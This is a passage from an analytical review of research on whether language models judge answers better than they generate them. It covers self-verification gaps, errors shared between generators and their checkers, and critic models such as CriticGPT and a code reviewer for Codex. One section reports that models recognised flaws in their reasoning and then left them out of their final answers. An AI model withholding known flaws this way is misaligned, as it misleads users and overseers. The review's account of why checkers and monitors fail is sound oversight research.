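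The most direct recent evidence against an advantage for judging comes from *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026). Two models answered questions about a short passage that contained all the information they needed, and then each model judged its own answers. Because the models had the passage for both tasks, neither task was easier merely because it required less remembered knowledge. On three of the four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

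This result needs careful reading because, as with the summaries earlier, the accuracy of the verdicts depends on how many of the answers are flawed. A judge that accepts everything is right exactly as often as the generator. To score higher than the generator, a judge must correctly reject more answers than it wrongly rejects, and this gets harder as the generator improves. The verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, shows the effect:

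| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy of the verdicts | Accuracy of the accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| 95.0% | 89.0% | 98.3% |

The verifier is equally skilled in every row. It looks much better than the generator when the generator is 60% accurate and worse when the generator is 95% accurate, but even at 95%, filtering by its verdicts removes about two thirds of the errors. So if the benchmarks differ in difficulty, a judge of constant skill could score below the generator on three of them and above it on a harder fourth. If Bandyopadhyay scored verdicts by their plain accuracy, the judges on three benchmarks did worse than accepting every answer, but they could still have been useful as filters.

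Two further findings from the same study are harder to explain by scoring. First, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and gave very little to the answer they were judging. Attention here is a measurable quantity inside the model that determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. Second, fine-tuning did not remove the imbalance. Training the models to answer made them accept too many answers, and training them to judge made their own answers worse.

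A model that gives poor verdicts may still have the information to judge well. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the internal states of small models contain a lot of information about the quality of answers, even when the models are weak at generation, and proposes that evaluation therefore requires much less capacity than generation. If so, some of the failures in experiments like Bandyopadhyay's may come from how models reach a verdict in words.

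Evidence on the other side comes from difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected step-by-step solutions from the then-leading models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems were open-ended. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one or lacked sufficient justification, and they accepted 58% of the steps.

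Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks.

But here too, a verifier that accepted every step would score the share of steps that were right, so the result only shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones, which is a low bar. The paper's averages imply that GPT-4.1, a weaker verifier, accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Yet about 63% of its verdicts were right, five points above the 58% it would have scored by accepting everything.

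Judging whole proofs can look easy when nearly all of them are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, so a judge that rejected all 72 without reading them would be right 94% of the time.

The strongest verifiers did well on both correct and incorrect steps, which is better evidence of real skill. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of step, was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at catching errors, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum problem-solving ability. Judging could still be somewhat easier than solving, but these results are inconsistent with the two abilities being independent.

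### What makes an answer easier or harder to judge

Results point both ways, so the nature of the task probably matters more than any general rule. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Davidson and colleagues make a related distinction between gaps concerning facts, computation and aesthetic judgment. Five features of tasks seem especially useful for judging a model's work, and one task can have several of them.

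A quick, exact test does the most to make judging an answer easier than producing it. With one, a person can check a completed sudoku, or use unit tests to check a program without reading its code. But the test has to exist, and the judge has to carry it out. In Bandyopadhyay's experiment, a model could have checked each answer against the passage but mostly didn't. A test may also cover less than people assume. A layperson can quickly check whether photos load on a website like Instagram but can't tell whether the site is leaking passwords, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site is working properly is only partly true.

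A judge can reject an answer because of one local error, such as a false step in a proof, without understanding the whole answer or knowing how to fix it. This probably explains part of the positive result on olympiad mathematics, and it is the main reason a good critique is easy to confirm. The error can still be hard to find. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect verifier scores 100, GPT-5 scored 86 when it labelled every step as right or wrong, but only 70 when it had to name the first wrong step. Part of the difference may be because every step that depends on a mistake is also wrong, so a verifier that detects the mistake late still labels many steps correctly.

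Finding a local error also takes extended reasoning. When Pandit and colleagues let the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer, its score for labelling steps rose from 61 to 75. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved on a single one. They argue that a verifier has to follow a proof in order, so combining several quick judgments can't replace working through the proof carefully once.

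Judging an answer can be easier than producing it when the answer depends on a fact, because people and models can often recognise facts they can't recall. To study this, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including cures for diseases that don't exist. They wrote ten differently worded sentences about each fact and trained eight open models from four families on the sentences. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact, confirm it and reject a false version.

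Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could state them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. More training usually closed the gap, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept it throughout. A likely reason for the gap is that a vague association between a disease and a cure is enough to answer yes or no, whereas stating the cure requires every part of its name. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

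When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to state the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A model used as a verifier after such training would approve outdated claims that it would no longer make itself.

They then looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 families, using stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where a subject had little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify the facts but not state them, and with still more they could do both. So missing knowledge makes judging an answer easier than producing it only in a middle range of coverage. The width of that range must also depend on how plausible the false alternatives are.

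The type of false answer may also explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. Each model judged its own answers, and a model already finds the wrong answers it has just produced plausible, so they are harder for it to reject than wrong answers from elsewhere. This is a reason to be cautious about using the invented-facts result to predict self-critique. The invented-facts result does fit well with Bandyopadhyay's, in which the passage supplied the knowledge and the advantage of judging mostly disappeared.

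An omission makes judging harder because the text contains nothing false to point to. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted both steps. To notice a missing case, a judge has to work out the full list of cases, which is a large part of solving the problem. The same is true of noticing a missing security check in a program.

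Pandit and colleagues report that verifiers repeatedly accepted incomplete arguments in the solutions they inspected, but they don't give the share of missed errors that were omissions. It is therefore too early to conclude that omissions explain why weak verifiers tend to accept nearly everything. Omissions also seem unlikely to explain the question-answering results, because there is little to leave out of a short answer.

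**A vague standard** creates a different problem, since two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong. *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, a later post that takes up Wentworth's argument, uses the example of buying a fridge. A shopper can't write down a test that a fridge passes only if it is the best choice by her long-term values. This is compatible with Leike's example of phones, which compares choosing a phone with building one. Choosing is certainly easier than building, but the shopper has to certify that her choice is the best, and the difficulty of manufacturing fridges doesn't make that easier.

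A vague standard may explain some of the disagreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, but not the failures on olympiad proofs or on questions about a passage, where the standard was much clearer. Judging can still be useful when the standard is vague. Saunders and colleagues' models improved their summaries by selecting among them, even though no exact test of a good summary exists. A judge comparing two summaries of the same passage can often see that one is better without knowing where to set the pass mark. Comparison stops helping when the judge can't see the important differences. Leike gives the example of food supplements, which buyers can't evaluate without a laboratory, and notes that the market is often full of poor ones.

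## Does self-critique improve as models grow?

Larger models are usually better at finding flaws. In self-critique, though, a larger model also has to criticise better answers, whose remaining flaws are harder to find. Self-critique therefore improves with size only if the model's skill at finding flaws grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Self-critique could "improve" in the sense that a model detects a larger share of its errors, or in the sense that it leaves fewer errors undetected. Suppose a small model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and detects 28 of its errors, while a large one gets 10 wrong and detects 5. The large model detects a smaller share of its errors (50% against 70%), but it leaves only 5 undetected, compared with 12 for the small model. Someone who only wants correct answers should prefer the large model. The share matters more to a supervisor, who needs to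 know how likely the critic is to expose an actual mistake.

### The first results

Saunders and colleagues observed both trends in 2022. They ranked their five models by how well each one predicted the fine-tuning data, not by size, because the models had learned from different pre-training data. Labellers found something to criticise about 20% less often in the most capable model's summaries than in the least capable model's. When the researchers paired critics with generators of different capability, better critics wrote helpful critiques more often, but better generators' summaries were harder to criticise, even when a labeller had already found a flaw in them.

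When models criticised their own summaries, labellers found the more capable models' critiques helpful more often.

Labellers miss some flaws, so the larger models' worst mistakes may not have been counted, which would make their self-critique look better than it was. But self-critique also improved with model size when Saunders and colleagues counted every summary, including those in which the labeller had found no flaws, so missed flaws probably don't fully explain the trend. The trend was less consistent on the synthetic tasks. Saunders and colleagues saw "no strong reason" to believe that it was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques.

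A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) got more discouraging results in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. To keep larger models from facing fewer flawed answers, they took one right and one wrong answer for each question and generator. They preferred convincing mistakes, such as the wrong answer the generator gave most often. The critic analysed each answer in words and then gave a verdict. Only the verdict was scored, so strictly speaking the test measured verification rather than critique.

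When judging their own answers, medium-sized and smaller models from Google's PaLM 2 family and Meta's LLaMA families did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM 2 model did clearly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It scored only 54% on computer programs, which it had to judge without running.

Self-critique improved with size on GSM8K but stayed near chance at every size on TruthfulQA and on the programs. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in school mathematics are mostly slips in reasoning or calculation, which a model can catch by checking its work. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA tends to come from a falsehood the model has learned, which still affects the model when it checks. Larger models were generally good at criticising smaller models' answers, so part of the difficulty was specific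 to criticising their own.

### Does more pre-training widen the gap?

Song and colleagues tested many more models, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have only been pre-trained, so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison. Each model judged its own answers to questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark.

They report that small models cannot improve by filtering their own answers, because Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had gaps of zero or less with nearly every way of verifying. Their other results are less clear-cut. With thresholds chosen to work well, Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap under all three methods shown below, although two of the gaps were tiny. The gaps are in percentage points:

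| Qwen-2 model | Probability of "Correct" | Score out of ten | Yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 1.5B | 5.27 | 2.78 | 1.26 |
| 7B | 4.66 | 1.97 | 2.36 |
| 72B | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.51 |

Only the yes-or-no verdicts rise steadily with size. Song and colleagues found no consistent trend in the absolute gap across all the families, but the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute for some methods, notably the score out of ten. They conjecture that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount within a family, though that amount differs between families.

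Accuracy points gained and the share of errors removed can rank models differently. Luo and colleagues had models discard the GSM8K answers they judged wrong before taking a majority vote. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.0% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. ChatGPT gained more points, but the check removed only 3% of its errors, compared with nearly 10% of GPT-4's.

How much of the rise in the relative gap could come from better generation alone? The fixed-verifier example showed that some of it could. With p for the generator's accuracy, and a and b for the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, the relative gap on a single question is

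p(a − b) / (b + p(a − b)).

This grows with p whenever a is greater than b. So among models that all have a positive gap, better generation could in principle explain the entire rise.

But if a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, a equals b and the formula gives a gap of zero at every p, so better generation alone can't create a gap. A gap that first appears in the largest models is therefore better evidence that verification has improved than a gap that only widens.

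Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and this improved accuracy notably only for the largest models, such as Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers did not help. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, but 25.8% of the answers it kept after filtering were right. If all the puzzles were equally hard, its checking multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.6. Checking a sudoku is simple in theory, but smaller models apparently couldn't do it reliably.

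The result was the opposite on factual questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 14% with Qwen-2 1.5B to 41% with Qwen-2 72B, but the gap stayed below one point. The larger models were no better at identifying their own wrong answers, much as on TruthfulQA.

A further experiment varied the generator and the verifier separately. With the generator fixed, larger verifiers produced larger gaps. Since generation did not change, this is good evidence that verification itself improves with size. With the verifier fixed, larger generators produced smaller gaps, which Song and colleagues attribute to errors that are harder to detect. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if larger generators made fewer errors. The two explanations can only be distinguished by measuring how often verifiers reject wrong answers.

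### Better generators make errors that are harder to reject

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Where they could, they gave the verifiers four right and four wrong answers to each problem. They separately recorded how often each verifier accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

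Verifiers accepted right answers at a similarly high rate whether the generator was weak or strong, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Suppose that a generator is right 80% of the time on every question and that the verifier accepts all the right answers. Filtering would raise accuracy to 93% if the verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers, but only to 83% if it rejected 17%.

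Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of strength, because Qwen3-32B is also closely related to the verifier and Llama-3.1-8B isn't. But the decline appeared with nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects, so a close relationship between the models can't explain most of it.

The kind of error seems to matter more. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for surface errors, such as an answer that contradicts itself, and found fewer of them in stronger generators. A strong generator might miss a case early in a solution and then reason consistently from that mistake, so there is nothing odd for a verifier to detect. As a model improves, a larger share of its errors seems to be of this kind.

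On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers but did not consistently accept more wrong ones. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems. In one of the harder groups, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

A stronger verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o helped little more than Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems, and on strong generators' answers generally. Filtering answers with a verifier helped weak and medium-strength generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B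 by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

This is discouraging for self-critique, where the generator and the verifier get stronger together. On hard problems, a better verifier helps little, while a better generator makes errors that are harder to reject.

### Checking oneself, one's relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues compared three cases: a model checking its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Their main comparison covered 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All had received further training after pre-training ("post-training").

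Gains were largest when models checked answers from other model families and smallest when they checked their own. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Larger models still tended to judge answers more accurately.

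These results seem to contradict the rising relative gap in Song and colleagues' study, but the two studies tested different kinds of model. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained something from checking themselves, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing, perhaps because they already check their work while writing an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of the older families'.

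If that explanation is right, these models may find many of their errors before they finish the answer, leaving a second check only the errors they missed. A small gain from the second check then doesn't mean that they can't criticise themselves. Searching for phrases is a crude measure, though, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. A more convincing test would stop one model from checking as it writes and see whether the gain returns.

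Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In both families, post-training made the models much better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families. It also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking.

Training on self-checked answers can also shrink the gap. Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A likely reason is that a generator trained on answers its own verifier accepts keeps the errors that the verifier misses.

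The advantage of checking other model families over self-checking may be smaller than it looks, because those families include much weaker models, whose errors are easier for a strong model to reject than its own. Verifier gain also has less room to grow when the generator is good. A fairer test would give each verifier equally accurate generators from its own family and from others.

Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. This makes it more likely that kinship between models is itself part of the problem, although two strong models may also write similar solutions because both are usually right.

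### Errors that a generator and its checker share

A checker from another company helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

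On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company shared errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size.

A second study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), supports this. It sorted 130 models into five bands by performance and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers, which reduces the chance that two models are similar because one was trained from the other. Mistakes still became more similar as capability rose. Judges were also less biased when they were less similar to the models they judged.

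Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. Good models make few real errors, so faulty keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

If most of the agreement is real, though, the growing similarity of models' errors can cancel the benefit of a better checker. A checker that works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches it will accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If it fails half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers. A better checker might fail only 40% of those questions but pick the same wrong option 75% of the time, and still accept 30%.

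Kim and colleagues saw the consequences when they graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A developer who wants an independent critic would therefore do better to measure how often the critic and the generator fail on the same questions, since choosing a critic from a different company doesn't ensure independence.

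### Noticing flaws without being asked

In all these experiments, researchers tell the model to look for errors. In ordinary use, people may not ask for this, and a model's training then seems to matter more than its size. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 3,146 flawed requests to 14 models that can process images, without telling them to look for flaws. In some requests, the text contradicted the picture or the picture was missing. Others could not be answered from the information supplied. This tests criticism of a user's input, not self-critique.

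On average the models pointed out a flaw in only a third of the requests. An overall score out of 100 combined this rate with the quality of the diagnosis and of the response:

| Family | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235B | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 series | GPT-5-mini | 22.9 |
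| GPT-5 series | GPT-5.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 series | GPT-5.2 | 24.9 |

Scores within a model family differed by less than 10 points, while scores in different families differed by up to 37. The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored higher than GPT-5.2, though it wasn't a better critic in every respect. The GPT-5 models objected less often, but their diagnoses were more accurate when they did.

Five of the models also produced reasoning that the researchers could compare with the final answer. These models identified the flaw in 42% to 51% of the requests in their reasoning, but in only 15% to 40% in their final answers. On average, 46% of the flaws that appeared in the reasoning were missing from the answer. Li and colleagues think the models suppress these findings to comply with the request. Whatever the cause, this is more direct evidence than the positive CD gap that models can recognize flaws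 they don't report, because the reasoning states the flaw.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models are the newest in any of these studies, and the large comparisons of self-checking used older models. Newer frontier models could detect more of their own errors, or report more of the errors they detect, but these results can't show whether they do either.

The benchmark also contained only flawed requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect detection rate and could lose marks only on diagnosis and response. Qwen3-VL's lead could therefore come partly from being more inclined to object, which would be a nuisance in ordinary use, where most requests are sound.

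## How well do critic models find bugs in code and flaws in other answers?

A critic model that objects too often can still be useful if the person it advises rejects the bad objections. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing how many flaws people found in summaries with and without a critic's help.

### Summaries with a deliberate flaw

Saunders and colleagues gave each labeller a passage a few pages long and a summary of one aspect of it. The labellers listed every flaw they could find, without a time limit. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques by the researchers' best model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted each would be. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. The same model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, including misleading versions with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

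Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But the results would look the same if labellers had simply believed the model. To test this, the writers of the misleading summaries checked which labellers had found the deliberate flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

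| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The 18-point difference in the first row is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Recall rose while precision stayed almost the same, which is better than a critic would do by just reporting more flaws. The labellers still made more false criticisms in total, because they wrote more critiques at about the same precision. Even with help, they missed the deliberate flaw more often than they found it.

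Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, especially omissions from the summary, though labellers also found more of the serious flaws. No comparison group saw eight useless critiques, so part of the gain could have come from prompting people to look harder, regardless of the critiques' quality.

In a separate comparison, labellers found the model's critiques considerably less helpful than human-written ones. A critic can therefore be useful without being better than its supervisor, as long as it finds some flaws the supervisor would miss.

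### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic models of 2022 learned by imitating human critiques. CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 critic, started from a GPT-4 model and learned from people's ratings of its critiques. But raters comparing two critiques of an ordinary program often can't tell whether either has missed something important, so they may judge by style instead. Many ordinary programs also have no serious bug to find.

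McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. Not every bug met this condition, but asking for it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial or invented ones, and how good it was overall. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. The inserted bugs seem to have been essential, because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained only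 on unaltered code did much worse.

The last step was a search that needed no further training. CriticGPT writes a critique by quoting a passage of code and commenting on it. The search makes it begin a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It extends each of these with another quotation, again in four ways, and continues for four rounds, which produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

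reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

OpenAI could adjust the balance between precision and recall without retraining the critic, by changing the bonus a critique receives for each passage it quotes. A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which have higher recall but lower precision. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a generator.

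### What CriticGPT found and what it invented

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural errors, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already noticed. On the natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. On the inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the human reviewers did.

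The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. McAleese and colleagues think the reviews fell short mainly because they were brief, and also because some reviewers didn't know the relevant libraries and some bugs were hard. The researchers have no doubt that some people could beat the models. The study compared the models with the people who would otherwise check ChatGPT's training data. That is the relevant comparison for OpenAI, but we can learn little from it about how the models compare with expert programmers.

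The 63% figure measures how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, not how many bugs it found. The contractors did not know who had written each critique, and they had a description of the known bug to check against. But they judged overall quality, including style and conciseness. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques even though these contained trivial and invented bugs much more often than human critiques did.

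In the file-access example from the start of this report, CriticGPT was right that a directory called "/safedir_old" would pass the check. It also warned that opening files only for reading could create "unintended vulnerabilities", and that printing error messages could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of these other issues. A supervisor who knows Python can dismiss such warnings quickly, but one who doesn't may waste time on them or reward a worse function that avoids them.

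People removed some of these false alarms when they worked with the critic. Contractors in these teams started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and rarely added new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer trivial or invented bugs, though still more than those of people working alone. At a given rate of false claims, the teams caught more bugs than the models did alone. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, so adding a person to the critic did not visibly increase overall preference.

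In an appendix, however, McAleese and colleagues report that seeing critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to very hard programming problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed automatic tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and could not run any code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce any correct solution to these problems, whereas the critic got one attempt per solution and no search. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in computation explains the result. If so, a critic may need resources closer to the generator's on very difficult work, where supervisors most need help.

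A discriminator's score may not reflect every flaw a model can detect. In the same research, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognise code with inserted bugs and looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest one was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54% of these cases. Critique found flaws here that discrimination missed, the reverse of the positive CD gap on summaries.

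### Answers that people had called flawless

CriticGPT's training concentrated on code, but McAleese and colleagues also ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6% of the time.

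The two percentages appear to have different bases, so the critic was not necessarily four times as good as a second reader. The 24% covers only answers that the critic objected to. If it objected to half of the answers, its critiques lowered the ratings of 12% of all answers. If it objected to a quarter, the figure would be 6%, the same as for a plain second reading, although people would have reread only a quarter of the answers.

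Unlike with the summaries that had a deliberate flaw, nobody knew in advance which of these answers contained errors. Some contractors may have lowered a rating because a critique was persuasive rather than right. Even so, the result is good evidence that a critic can direct people to answers worth rechecking, and that some of what CriticGPT learned from code carried over to other subjects.

### What "30 times more compute" means

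McAleese and colleagues also estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. They trained critics of several sizes, without the final search, and compared them with ChatGPT models. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and critic training reduced the misses further. The researchers then extended ChatGPT's trend to estimate how much larger it would have to be to match the full-sized critic.

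If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the share of missed bugs by 10 percentage points and critic training lowered it by 15, matching the critic through compute alone would take about 32 times (10^1.5) as much compute. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed effect of compute. It would be 18 times if a tenfold increase lowered misses by 12 points, and 75 times if it lowered them by 8. McAleese and colleagues call their own estimate naive.

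It also depends on the inserted bugs, which were the kind CriticGPT had trained on. On natural errors, the critic without the search was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, partly because it had learned to leave out error types that were rare among the inserted bugs. The production version of ChatGPT had also received more fine-tuning than the critic. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, the critic had better precision and recall on natural errors too.

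The estimate also doesn't compare total costs, because it leaves out several months of contractors' work. McAleese and colleagues did not report whether critic training made the model better or worse at writing code, so the estimate can't show that critique improved more than generation, let alone 30 times more. It does suggest that suitable data can improve bug-finding a lot without a larger model.

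### A reviewer for whole projects

CriticGPT reviewed short, standalone pieces of code. The reviewer that OpenAI later built for Codex, its coding agent, checks pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers can review before adding them to a project's shared code. Trębacz and colleagues write that most earlier attempts showed the model little more than the changed lines. They gave their reviewer access to the project's entire repository and let it run code.

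In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, reviewers caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when they could search the repository and run code. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. Such access can help when, for example, a change makes a function return an empty result instead of an error if a file is missing. The changed lines may look fine, but a reviewer that can search the repository might find a backup program that relies on the error, and could then run it to see what happens.

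The preference for precision, which Trębacz and colleagues defend with the formula described earlier, does not mean reporting only the most probable bugs. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and that a false alarm costs another 20 in distraction and lost trust. The table shows the expected value of reporting four findings, in minutes of work:

| Finding | Saved if correct | Probability correct | Expected value |
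|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, fairly likely | 60 | 0.5 | 30 − 10 − 10 = +10 |
| Ordinary bug, doubtful | 60 | 0.3 | 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 |
| Security hole, unlikely | 600 | 0.1 | 60 − 10 − 18 = +32 |
| Typing error in a comment, certain | 5 | 1.0 | 5 − 10 − 0 = −5 |

An ordinary bug is worth reporting here if it is more than 37.5% likely to be real, while the threshold for the security hole is below 5%. The typing error isn't worth mentioning even though the reviewer is certain of it. A reviewer using the formula must therefore estimate both how serious a problem is and how likely it is to be real. A reviewer that overstates severity, as CriticGPT did, will report too much even if its probabilities are accurate.

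OpenAI uses the reviewer on all its internal pull requests, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

An edit by the author is useful evidence that the bug was real, because the author usually knows what the code is for and has to live with the result. It isn't proof, because Codex often helped to make the change, and accepting a harmless suggestion may then take less effort than arguing with it. An author may also ignore a correct comment or postpone the fix. Edits provide no evidence about the 64% of pull requests on which the reviewer made no comment, some of which presumably contained bugs.

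The difference between 46% and 53% is equally hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on code from its own model, which would fit the research on self-checking. Codex's code might also contain fewer real bugs, or people might care less about improving code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both sets of pull requests, but acknowledge that the sets differ. They also report that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive and that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. Both claims come from the company that sells the tool, and the second is given without a number or a comparison group.

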